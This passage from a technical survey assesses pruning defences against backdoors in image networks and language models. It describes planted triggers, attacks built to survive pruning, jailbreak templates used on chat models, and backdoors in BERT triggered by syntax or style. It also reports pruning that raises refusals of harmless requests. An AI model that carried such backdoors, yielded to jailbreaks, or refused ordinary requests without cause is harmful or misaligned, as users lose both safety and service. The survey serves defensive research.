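| C | 0.6 | 1.2 | 85% | 30% |
| D | 1.4 | 2.8 | 50% | 100% |

Before pruning, a triggered stop sign scores 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so the network classifies it as a speed-limit sign. Pruning B lowers the score to −3 and removes the backdoor. Removing C as well makes the network misclassify three stop signs, with or without the trigger. These are ordinary errors, but they happen to put the signs in the attacker's class, so the attack success rate rises again. A defender who accepts a drop of four points in clean accuracy would keep C and D.

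Fine-tuning without pruning often fails as a defence. A backdoor neuron outputs zero on clean inputs, so the loss on those inputs has no gradient with respect to the neuron's weights. Fine-tuning therefore leaves those weights unchanged, whereas pruning removes the neuron.

Liu and colleagues tested three backdoors. The table gives the attack success rate in percent. For pruning alone, they stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

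| Task and trigger | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, a pair of sunglasses | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits, a noise pattern | 77 | 13 | 44 | 2 |
| Traffic signs, a sticky note | 99 | 35 | 92 | 29 |

Fine-pruning raised clean accuracy by 2.4 points on traffic signs and lowered it by at most 0.2 points elsewhere. The traffic-sign attack still succeeded 29% of the time, which looks high partly because any wrong answer counts as a success, not just one chosen class. In the three networks, the attack success rate fell sharply only after pruning removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. Stopping too early would have left the backdoor intact, and the defender cannot see when this drop happens.

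The method also relies on the backdoor neurons being quiet on clean inputs, which an attacker who expects pruning can avoid.

### Neurons that react to small changes in their weights

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, use an adversarial attack on neurons instead of pixels to find neurons that are sensitive to changes in their weights and biases. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias, the constant added to its weighted sum, by 1 + ξ. They choose δ and ξ between −ε and ε to raise the loss on clean images as much as possible.

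Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under the same limit. Most of their wrong answers were the attacker's class, even though no image contained the trigger. Suppose a backdoor neuron has a weighted sum of 3 on a clean image and a bias of −3.5. The total is −0.5, so the neuron outputs 0. With ε = 0.4, the attack can raise the sum to 4.2 and the bias to −2.1, so the neuron outputs 2.1, as if the trigger were present.

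Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) learns a mask that keeps the network accurate under such changes. For n neurons with weights w and biases b, it solves

min over m of α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

where L is the loss on clean images, and each mask entry multiplies all the weights of one neuron. The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second lowers the mask for neurons whose perturbation does the most damage. The entries of m may take any value from 0 to 1. The algorithm runs as follows:

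1. Set every mask entry to 1.
2. Draw random values of δ and ξ within the limit, then take one gradient step that raises the loss, and clip the result to the limit.
3. Take a gradient step on the mask that lowers the whole objective, and clip its entries to between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually 2,000 times.
5. Remove the neurons whose entries are below 0.2 and restore the others to full strength.

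Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) doesn't fine-tune the network after pruning. Batch normalisation would cancel a change to the weights and bias together, so in networks that use it, ANP perturbs the normalisation's scale and shift instead.

Wu and Wang tested six attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using 500 clean images. Pruning reduced the average attack success rate from 97.6% to 1.2% and clean accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Without the perturbation term (α = 1), no mask entry came close to zero and the attack success rate stayed high throughout the search. Identifying the backdoor neurons therefore depends on the perturbations as well as the learned mask.

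The result depends on how strongly ANP perturbs the neurons. The table shows the attack success rate after pruning for Blend, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image.

| Gradient steps per perturbation | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 13.4% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 31.3% |

A weak perturbation misses backdoor neurons, while a very strong one makes too many other neurons look suspicious. Clean accuracy stays between 92.7% and 94.3% in all eight cases, so the defender can't use it to detect a bad choice. Wu and Wang suggest planting a known backdoor in a network and using it to tune the settings. In their experiments, settings chosen this way also worked against other attacks.

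### Channels with unusually large weights

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, need no images at all. They reason that a small trigger can change the prediction only if some channels react strongly to small changes in the image. They measure this by each channel's Lipschitz constant, which for channel k in layer l is at most

‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · … · σ(W_{l−1})

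Here w_k contains the channel's own weights, and σ(W) is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch a change in its input. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so only their own weights matter for comparing them. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) has three steps:

1. For each channel, combine the filter with any batch normalisation that follows it, arrange the weights as a matrix with one row per input channel, and compute σ of that matrix.
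2. In each layer, compute the mean μ and the standard deviation s of these values.
3. Remove every channel whose value exceeds μ + u · s.

The setting u is 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. To check their reasoning, Zheng and colleagues measured how much each channel's output changed when they added a trigger to the images. The channels whose output changed most usually had the highest bounds.

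On CIFAR-10, CLP cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and clean accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. Pruning a ResNet-18 took 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor.

However, the threshold works only when backdoor channels are rare. Suppose a layer has 20 channels, and 19 have a value of 1 while the backdoor channel has a value of 5. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so with u = 3 the threshold is 3.8 and CLP removes the backdoor channel. If three of the 20 channels have a value of 5, the threshold rises to 5.9 and CLP removes none of them. The best u also varies between architectures. It was about 9 for VGG-16, but that value failed on the other networks. Values from 3 to 4 generally worked. A defender with no data can't check whether the chosen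 u has damaged clean accuracy.

Li, Jiang and Yi also use the size of the weights but combine it with clean images. Their method, MNP, learns a mask by minimising

L(m ⊙ θ) + λ · Σ over filters of ‖filter‖ · m

The penalty is greatest for large filters, so a large filter keeps its mask value only if the network needs it to classify clean images. This alone removed simple backdoors, but some advanced attacks produce backdoor filters with small weights. Li, Jiang and Yi therefore first train the network to do badly on clean images, which shrinks the clean filters and makes the backdoor filters large by comparison.

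### Filters that lose their role when the network relearns

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, had earlier built a whole defence on this kind of unlearning. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) has three stages, all using the same few clean images:

1. **Unlearn.** Adjust all the weights to increase the loss on the clean images, until accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. Call the resulting weights θ̂.
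2. **Recover.** Hold θ̂ fixed and give each filter a mask value that starts at 1. Adjust these values between 0 and 1 to minimise L(m ⊙ θ̂) on the clean images.
3. **Prune.** Return to the original weights and remove the filters with the lowest mask values, stopping when the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable.

Unlearning mainly damages the network's ability to classify clean images, because it uses only clean images. The backdoor largely survives, and the damaged network tends to predict the attacker's target class for every image, so the defender can identify that class. The last stage returns to the original weights, so the damage doesn't carry over to the pruned network.

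Li and colleagues think that recovery makes the network reuse backdoor filters to compensate for lost clean features, and that this lowers those filters' mask values. A simpler explanation may be that the mask values start at their maximum, so recovery can only turn filters down. If the damaged network keeps predicting the attacker's class, turning down the filters that cause that prediction is an easy way to lower the loss.

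The method needs the first stage, unlearning, to adjust single weights and the second, recovery, to adjust only whole filters. If recovery could adjust every weight, it could reverse the unlearning and reveal nothing. Li and colleagues tried all four combinations of weights and filters in the two stages on a BadNets backdoor, and only this one removed the backdoor throughout the network.

Using 500 clean images, RNP lowered the average success rate of 12 attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 96.3% to 5.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. RNP removed between 28 and 155 neurons. For BadNets, removing 41 neurons cut the success rate from 100% to 0.2%. The highest remaining success rate was 15.2%, for an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. On 12 classes of ImageNet, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 93.9% to 8.9%, and clean accuracy fell by three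 percentage points.

More clean data could make RNP worse. For two attacks with triggers that cover the whole image, clean accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to below 30% when the defender used 5,000 images. Li and colleagues suspect that thorough unlearning causes RNP to misclassify clean neurons as backdoor ones. They also report that RNP works poorly when the attacker has poisoned 1% of the training data or less, or when the network is compact, such as EfficientNet.

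### A mask and its inverse

The methods above assess a mask by the network that remains after pruning. Dunnett and colleagues also test what the mask removes. Their method, Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), learns a mask that removes the backdoor and an inverse mask that removes clean behaviour and keeps the backdoor. "Invertible" refers to swapping the pruned and kept channels, not to undoing the pruning. The swap should produce a network that performs badly on its ordinary task but still responds to the trigger. If the network doesn't respond to the trigger, the mask prunes the wrong channels.

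Most channels serve both purposes, so IMS learns two numbers for each one. The number a says which side a channel belongs to, and s says how far both sides share it. The mask and its inverse are

mask = S(k(a − 0.5)) + s · S(k(0.5 − a))

inverse = S(k(0.5 − a)) + s · S(k(a − 0.5))

where S is the sigmoid function. A large k makes S act almost like a switch, with these results:

| a | s | Mask | Inverse | Treated as |
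|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Clean |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Backdoor |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Shared |

Without shared channels, the mask and its inverse would have to divide the network into two complete networks, each with at least one channel from every layer.

IMS learns these numbers by comparing the class probabilities p and q of two versions of the network:

agreement loss = −log(Σ p_c · q_c)

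disagreement loss = −log(1 − Σ p_c · q_c)

The sums run over the classes c. If the two versions give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the agreement loss is 0.30 and the disagreement loss 1.35. If the second gives (0.1, 0.9) instead, they are 1.71 and 0.20. The optimisation uses these losses in three steps:

1. **Find a first mask.** On clean images, the masked network should agree with the original and the inverse-masked network should disagree with it. A penalty on s, with strength λ, limits the number of shared channels.
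2. **Invent triggers.** For each clean image, find a change that alters the original network's prediction and makes the inverse-masked network give the same wrong answer. The inverse mask has removed the channels that only clean images need, so such a change probably works through the backdoor.
3. **Improve the mask.** Adjust a and s so that the masked network classifies the changed images as the original classified the clean ones. Keep the conditions from the earlier steps in force, and repeat steps 2 and 3.

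The invented triggers are only substitutes for the real one, but in most cases they sent more images to the attacker's class than chance would. IMS also tended to work better when the invented triggers sent more images to that class. The defender can't use this as a test, since it requires knowing the attacker's class.

Dunnett and colleagues ran IMS on 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and share of poisoned data. Besides the attack success rate, they measured whether the network again gave triggered images their correct labels. This is a stricter test, because the network may stop giving a triggered stop sign the attacker's label but still misclassify it as a warning sign. The table gives medians in percent, and the losses are relative to clean accuracy before pruning.

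| Clean images per class | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy | Shortfall on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 17.3 | 38.9 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 28.5 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 21.2 |

The amount of data has little effect on the attack success rate but a larger effect on the loss of clean accuracy. With two images per class, IMS disables most backdoors but greatly reduces clean accuracy. Its median loss of clean accuracy was also the largest of the seven pruning methods compared, although its attack success rate was the lowest.

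IMS failed badly against BadNets on Imagenette, where the attack's success rate was still 63% with 100 clean images per class and 90% with ten. On the other three datasets, the rate was below 10% with 100 images per class. Dunnett and colleagues describe the Imagenette results as close to those on the other datasets, but this is true only of the two other attacks they tested there.

IMS can also be sensitive to λ. Against an attack that uses a different trigger for each image, the attack success rate on a traffic-sign network was 1.1% at the default λ of 10 but 52.1% at 15. Leaving out the first step raised the success rate to 56.1%.

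In a preliminary test, Dunnett and colleagues applied IMS to vision transformers trained on traffic signs, masking individual dimensions of the internal representation instead of channels. The median attack success rate stayed below 7% for BadNets and at about zero for BPP, which uses a slight reduction in colour depth as its trigger. It remained between 67% and 73% for the attack with a different trigger for each image, no matter how many clean images they used.

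## How reliable is pruning against backdoors?

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it on a few attacks and networks, with settings they chose themselves. Tests that compare defences under the same conditions are a better guide to what a defender can expect. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), for example, lowered the average attack success rate from 96.3% to 5.0% in its developers' tests on CIFAR-10. In the 288 cases that Dunnett and colleagues later used to test their own method, the median attack success rate after RNP was above 70%, no matter how many clean images were available.

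### Two large comparisons

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) each tested 16 defences, including several that prune. The two comparisons aren't fully independent, because the second used the first's software and many of its default settings.

| | Wu and colleagues | Dunnett and colleagues |
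|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 12 | 8 |
| Networks | ResNet18, VGG19, ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 | ResNet18, VGG19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3 |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, traffic signs, Tiny ImageNet |
| Poisoned share of training data | 0.1% to 10% | 1% to 10% |
| Clean data | 5% of the training set for fine-tuning | 2, 10 or 100 images per class |
| Size | 11,492 pairs of attack and defence | 122,236 experiments |

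On a ResNet18 with 5% poisoned data, most of the defences that Wu and colleagues tested weakened the backdoor without greatly reducing clean accuracy. To combine the two effects, they use the score

(fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

where a negative fall counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. A score of 0.75 is ambiguous, because it could mean that the defence halved a 100% attack success rate at no cost, or that it removed the backdoor and 50 points of clean accuracy.

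By this score, most defences did well against BadNets, which adds a small patch to the image, but poorly against Blend, which adds a faint pattern over the whole image. Most also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets.

The effect of adding more poisoned data depended on the pruning method. It made backdoors harder to remove with Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), probably because the backdoor then occupies more neurons, as in the earlier example of 20 channels. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) worked fairly well against all but a few attacks, whatever the share of poisoned data. With fine-pruning, as that share grew, the attack success rate first rose and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest that a heavily poisoned network fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning on them changes its weights more.

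The pruning methods were also very sensitive to their settings. Changing the pruning threshold of ANP or CLP strongly affected both the attack success rate and clean accuracy, whereas two defences that make the network unlearn suspicious images were much less sensitive. This sensitivity is a serious weakness because a defender without the trigger can't tell which setting works.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that most newer defences don't substantially improve on the performance or consistency of two early ones. They also question the assumption that a network has separate clean and backdoor parts. In the data behind CLP, most filters respond to the trigger to some degree, and they don't form two distinct groups. Any threshold will therefore either leave some of the backdoor or remove filters that clean images need.

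### Pruning compared with fine-tuning

In their 2025 paper on Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), Dunnett and colleagues used the survey's design to compare seven pruning methods with three that rely on fine-tuning:

- FT-SAM fine-tunes the network to stay accurate on clean images even when its weights shift slightly.
- SAU fine-tunes it on altered images that the original and current versions of the network misclassify in the same way.
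- BTI-DBF uses pruning to prepare for fine-tuning.

AWM is a pruning method that resembles ANP but perturbs images instead of weights. NFT and FMP are more recent ways of learning a mask. Fine-pruning counts as pruning here, although it includes fine-tuning.

Each cell gives the median attack success rate and then the median loss of clean accuracy, both in percent. The loss is relative, so a fall from 60% to 54% counts as 10%.

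| Defence | 2 images per class | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5 / 3.2 | 6.0 / 6.2 | 12.4 / 0.4 |
| ANP | 51.4 / 0.0 | 25.2 / 0.0 | 16.7 / 0.0 |
| AWM | 79.0 / 0.0 | 74.7 / 0.0 | 66.5 / 0.4 |
| RNP | 71.1 / 0.0 | 80.6 / 0.0 | 80.6 / 0.0 |
| NFT | 48.6 / 8.6 | 52.0 / 3.8 | 34.5 / 1.4 |
| FMP | 76.7 / 5.4 | 59.0 / 3.3 | 32.0 / 0.4 |
| IMS | 5.6 / 17.3 | 4.7 / 9.8 | 4.2 / 6.5 |
| BTI-DBF | 4.6 / 26.0 | 2.4 / 14.7 | 1.9 / 7.8 |
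| FT-SAM | 4.6 / 19.0 | 4.8 / 3.6 | 3.3 / 0.0 |
| SAU | 1.9 / 23.5 | 2.0 / 11.6 | 2.3 / 4.5 |

With 100 clean images per class, FT-SAM is the best all-round choice because it leaves a lower attack success rate than any pruning method and has no median loss of accuracy. At all three amounts of data, fine-pruning, from 2018, leaves a lower attack success rate than every later pruning method except IMS.

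The test conditions partly explain why RNP's results look especially bad. Two of the four networks are compact, and a third of the cases have 1% poisoned data. RNP's developers had warned about both conditions, and only one case in three avoids both. RNP's median accuracy loss of zero suggests that it often removed too little.

These figures come from the developers of IMS, who had an interest in its success. The medians also leave out much of the variation. Results for ANP and NFT varied considerably between attacks, while FT-SAM and SAU left the backdoor largely intact in fewer cases. Blend and three other attacks were hard to counter with either pruning or fine-tuning.

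### When clean images are scarce

Dunnett and colleagues argue that pruning works better than fine-tuning when there is very little clean data. The table supports this for clean accuracy. With two images per class (20 images for CIFAR-10), the six older pruning methods lose at most 8.6% of clean accuracy, while the fine-tuning methods lose 19% to 26%. Fine-tuning so many weights on so few images probably causes overfitting.

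The table doesn't support the claim for backdoor removal. The same six pruning methods leave attack success rates of 30% to 79%, compared with 2% to 5% after fine-tuning. AWM's developers designed it for scarce data because they found that ANP stopped working with fewer than 100 images, but in this comparison AWM does worse than ANP, with a median attack success rate of 79%.

IMS removes backdoors about as well as fine-tuning does, but it loses most of pruning's advantage in clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy falls by 17.3%, only slightly less than FT-SAM's 19.0%. IMS has a clearer advantage in restoring the correct labels of triggered images when few images are available. With two images per class, the median shortfall on triggered images is 38.9% for IMS and 55.3% for FT-SAM. With 100 per class, FT-SAM does better, at 15.5% against 21.2%.

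A defender with 20 images can therefore either keep an accurate network that may still contain the backdoor or disable the backdoor and lose much of the network's accuracy. Both options may be unacceptable for a system that recognises traffic signs.

### Attackers who expect pruning

In 2018, Liu and colleagues tested an attack that can defeat the pruning stage of fine-pruning by making the backdoor depend on neurons that are also needed for clean inputs.

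Pruning alone failed against the new backdoor on all three tasks. In face recognition, the attack success rate didn't fall until clean accuracy was below 23%. In spoken digit recognition, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by about four points with the ordinary backdoor, but by 55 points with the new one. In traffic sign recognition, the attack success rate stayed high even as clean accuracy fell.

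Fine-tuning is more useful against this attack because clean images now activate the backdoor's neurons, so training on those images can change those neurons' weights. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | 78 | 52 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 90 | 42 | 37 |

Liu and colleagues' result for spoken digits contradicts their statement that fine-tuning and fine-pruning are equally effective against this attacker. They also model the contest as a game in which the defender's payoff is clean accuracy minus the attack success rate. For spoken digits, an attacker who knows the defence and picks the better of the two attacks can limit a defender who uses fine-tuning to a payoff of 0.47, but a defender who uses fine-pruning still gets 0.97. This calculation covers only those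 two attacks, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that fine-pruning would withstand every future attack.

In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) planted backdoors in networks that classify tabular data, which is rows of numbers and categories such as bank records. The backdoors often survived fine-pruning. The researchers tested this defence on two transformer networks, SAINT and FT-Transformer, with six datasets. They removed up to 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers and then fine-tuned the networks for five passes through the data.

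After fine-pruning, the attack success rate stayed above 60% in nine of the 12 cases. It fell to between 0.2% and 25.4% in the other three, all using FT-Transformer on two-class tasks. On a dataset of poker hands, fine-pruning lowered FT-Transformer's clean accuracy from almost 100% to 67.6%, but the attack still succeeded 74.9% of the time. Tajalli and colleagues suspect that larger and more complex datasets involve more neurons, which makes the backdoor harder to isolate. However, fine-pruning was designed for convolutional image networks, and they didn't test newer pruning methods, so the results mainly show that fine-pruning doesn't transfer reliably to tabular data.

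*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* reports an attack that succeeded 98% of the time both before and after pruning, but this is weaker evidence against pruning. The attacker never altered the classifier, which had trained only on clean data, so there was no planted backdoor for pruning to remove. The attack instead learned to make small changes to each input, which makes these inputs closer to adversarial examples.

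### Does a low attack success rate mean that the backdoor is gone?

A low attack success rate doesn't show whether the network still detects the trigger. In the earlier four-neuron network, any positive score meant a speed-limit sign, and a triggered stop sign scored 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, where the 6 came from the backdoor neuron B.

Suppose a defence reduces B's influence to 0.4 of its original strength. A triggered stop sign now scores 0.4 × 6 − 4 + 1 = −0.6, so the network classifies it correctly and the attack success rate is zero. But B still responds to the trigger. If later training raises its influence to 0.6, the score becomes 0.6 × 6 − 4 + 1 = 0.6 and the backdoor returns. If the defender had deleted B, the network would have had to learn to detect the trigger again.

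A stronger trigger could also revive this backdoor without any training. If it raised B's output to 8, the score would be 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that stronger versions of a trigger generally had higher success rates in undefended networks, including when the network had learned a weaker version. A test with only the original trigger could therefore miss a backdoor that a defence has weakened but not removed. Zhu, Liang and Wu give a similar warning in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense Through Re-activation Attack* (2024), which Dunnett and colleagues cite.

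Researchers can test whether a defence has left traces of a backdoor by measuring how quickly the network relearns it. They could train the purified network and one that never had a backdoor on the same few triggered images. If the purified network learns the backdoor faster, traces of it remained. This matters because developers often fine-tune downloaded networks on new data, which may also contain poisoned images. Deleting neurons should make relearning harder than shrinking their weights does, but only if the deleted neurons are the ones that detect the trigger. When clean and backdoor behaviour share neurons, some of the backdoor may remain in the neurons the defender has to keep.

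With 100 clean images per class, ANP's median attack success rate was 16.7%, but its median accuracy shortfall on triggered images was 56.9%. The network no longer assigned many of these images to the attacker's class, but it still misclassified them. The trigger may still disturb the network, or pruning may have damaged features needed to recognise the original object.

### Better masks and combined defences

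IMS shows that a better mask can remove far more backdoors than older pruning methods, though it somewhat reduces accuracy. MM-BD, which the survey by Dunnett and colleagues groups loosely with pruning, limits neurons' outputs instead of deleting the neurons. Triggers tend to produce unusually large outputs, so MM-BD learns an upper limit for each channel that barely affects clean images. In the four-neuron example, capping B at 2 would give a triggered stop sign a score of −1, so the network would classify it correctly.

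NPD, another method in this group, adds a layer that can turn down suspicious channels. It trains this layer on clean images altered to imitate a trigger. Because the defender doesn't know the attacker's target class, NPD may guess that it is the class with the second-highest score on each image. Dunnett and colleagues point out that NPD's developers didn't measure how often this guess is right. They also note that MM-BD's developers didn't report whether triggered images regained their correct labels.

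Combining pruning with fine-tuning has a clearer rationale, because each can deal with backdoor neurons that the other misses, but it doesn't guarantee a better result. With 100 images per class, BTI-DBF left a slightly lower attack success rate than FT-SAM, but lost 7.8% of clean accuracy while FT-SAM lost none. Dunnett and colleagues propose using IMS before FT-SAM or SAU, but leave this to future work.

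Liu and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. They worry that an attacker could choose weights from which fine-tuning settles on a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. Noise would move the network away from that starting point. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, but also everything else the network had learned. They leave open how much noise a defender would need.

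## Does pruning protect language models?

A large language model is a network with billions of weights that reads a text and writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Attacks on it differ from attacks on image classifiers because text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. An attacker can shift a pixel value by 1/255, but has to add, replace or rearrange whole tokens in a text, so neither the usual perturbation budget nor PGD carries over directly.

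Finding an attack text for a language model also takes far more computation than finding an attack image. The automated search in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) could test 76,800 candidates, 256 in each of 300 rounds, to find one attack text. PGD on an image often takes ten gradient steps. Repeating a search the size of the one in *ToxScreen* throughout adversarial training would take a very large amount of computation.

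The attacker's aim is often different too. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer one anyway. An answer has no single correct label, so researchers count refusals or use another model to judge whether the answer is harmful. A model that refuses everything scores as perfectly safe by these measures, so the number of harmless requests a model refuses also matters.

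Researchers could reuse more of the work on image networks when the language model was a classifier. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) proposes that BERT, an early language model, contains subnetworks that, when trained alone, become more robust to adversarial examples while keeping comparable accuracy. Its method learns the mask with an adversarial loss, so some of the robustness comes from training the mask, as with HYDRA.

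### Wanda

Retraining after pruning is rarely affordable for models with billions of weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a rule called Wanda that doesn't need it. They started from the observation that a few inputs to a layer can be about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight may have a large effect. Wanda scores the weight from input j to neuron i as

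score = |wᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖₂

where ‖xⱼ‖₂ is the ℓ2 length of the list of values that input j takes over some sample text. It then removes the weights with the lowest scores.

Suppose a neuron computes 0.2 · x₁ + 0.8 · x₂, where x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 1 in a one-token sample. The smallest-weight rule removes the 0.2 weight, which changes the output by 2. Wanda gives the two weights scores of 2 and 0.8, so it removes the larger weight, which changes the output by 0.8.

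Wanda removes the same share of incoming weights from every neuron. Sun and colleagues found that this works better for language models than ranking all of a layer's weights together, but they saw no such benefit in image classifiers. At 50% sparsity, Wanda lowered the average accuracy of LLaMA-7B from 60.0% to 54.2% on seven tasks, none of which involved an attack, while removing the smallest weights lowered it to 46.9%. The much larger LLaMA-2-70B lost almost no accuracy with Wanda on the same tasks.

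### Moderate pruning and jailbreaks

In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to prune three chat models with seven billion weights each: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They pruned only the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and did not fine-tune the models. These layers hold about a third of LLaMA-2's weights, so pruning them to 20% sparsity removes only 6% or 7% of the model's weights.

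Hasan and colleagues put 225 harmful requests into ten jailbreak templates, giving 2,250 prompts. At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-2's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of request. At 30%, the model resisted the jailbreaks less well than before pruning. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all. The researchers suggest that pruning helps only a model that already has enough safety training, though three models are too few to establish that.

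The table shows further results for LLaMA-2. The first row uses harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection, placed in the same ten templates. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Test | Unpruned | 10% sparsity | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, out of 5,720 prompts | 5,699 | 5,704 | 5,706 | 5,695 |
| Successful automated attacks, out of 10 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 48.3 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 47.0 |
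| School mathematics accuracy (%) | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 15.5 |

The AdvBench gain at 20% is seven prompts out of 5,720, because the unpruned model already refused nearly all of them. The automated attack provides even weaker evidence. Hasan and colleagues ran it on only ten requests for lack of computing power, and report the drop from four successes to none at 30% sparsity as statistically significant (p = 0.03). Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.09. The attack succeeded four times again at 40% sparsity, and resistance to the handwritten jailbreaks had worsened at 30%.

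Hasan and colleagues think pruning acts as a regulariser, which makes the model less likely to be distracted by the text around a harmful request. In the pruned LLaMA-2, tokens in the request attended more to one another and less to the jailbreak template, and this shift peaked at 20% sparsity, as did resistance to jailbreaks. That is consistent with their explanation, but the shift and the resistance could be correlated for another reason. All three models date from 2023, and a replication on current models is hard to find, although one may exist.

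### Cutting out harmful weights

A defender can also use Wanda's scores in reverse, by computing them on harmful text and removing the weights that score highest. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) presents such a defence for companies that let customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data. A few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. After fine-tuning, Antidote scores the weights on harmful questions with harmful answers and removes the top-scoring ones in a single step.

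Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B to classify the sentiment of sentences, using five mixtures of data in which up to half of the examples were harmful. On average, pruning the model with Antidote reduced the share of harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests from 73.5% to 60.9%, while accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 95.0% to 93.1%. When the fine-tuning data contained nothing harmful, Antidote did not help (52.9% of answers were harmful, compared with 52.3% without it).

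Removing more weights helps up to a point, as the results for different shares show.

| Weights removed | Harmful answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.6 | 95.0 |
| 5% | 68.7 | 94.5 |
| 10% | 64.6 | 93.4 |
| 15% | 58.9 | 91.1 |
| 25% | 57.0 | 80.1 |

Antidote probably does not find weights that are specifically harmful. When Huang and colleagues computed its scores on harmless data instead of harmful data, the share of harmful answers rose only from 67.4% to 68.5%. Most of the effect in that experiment must come from removing weights that matter for text in general.

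*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each weight's score on unsafe answers by its score on safe ones, and removes the weights with the highest ratios. Suppose weight A scores 8 on both, and weight B scores 3 on unsafe answers and 0.5 on safe ones. Antidote would remove A because it has the higher unsafe score, even though the model also needs A for safe answers. The ratio is 1 for A and 6 for B, so the newer method would remove B instead. It prunes one component of the model at a time, recomputes the scores after each, and stops once it has removed about 3% of all weights.

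The table shows three Mistral models before and after pruning. Quality is a score out of 10 for answers to ordinary questions.

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 22.8 → 1.2 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| 12 billion | 24.2 → 4.3 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| 23 billion | 15.8 → 3.8 | 16.3 → 24.3 | 8.90 → 8.06 |

These reductions are much larger than Antidote's, though nobody had deliberately corrupted these models. Si and colleagues call the loss of utility minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the 7B model refusing nearly half of the harmless requests. Removing 3% of its weights in one pass gave far worse results, with 11.2% harmful answers and a quality score of 2.70, so the gradual search matters.

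### Backdoors in language models

The trigger for a backdoor in a language model can be subtler than a sticker on a sign. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) planted two backdoors in BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. One was triggered by a rare sentence structure and the other by text in the style of the Bible or poetry. The defender had clean reviews but didn't know the trigger.

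The experiments compared six ways of removing attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The method that worked best against triggers based on sentence structure removes the heads whose weights have the smallest loss gradients on clean data, stops before validation accuracy falls below 85%, and then fine-tunes the model. The table gives the percentage of trigger-containing negative reviews that the model classified as positive.

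| Defence | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7 ± 4.0 | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4 ± 3.9 | 28.2 ± 3.8 |
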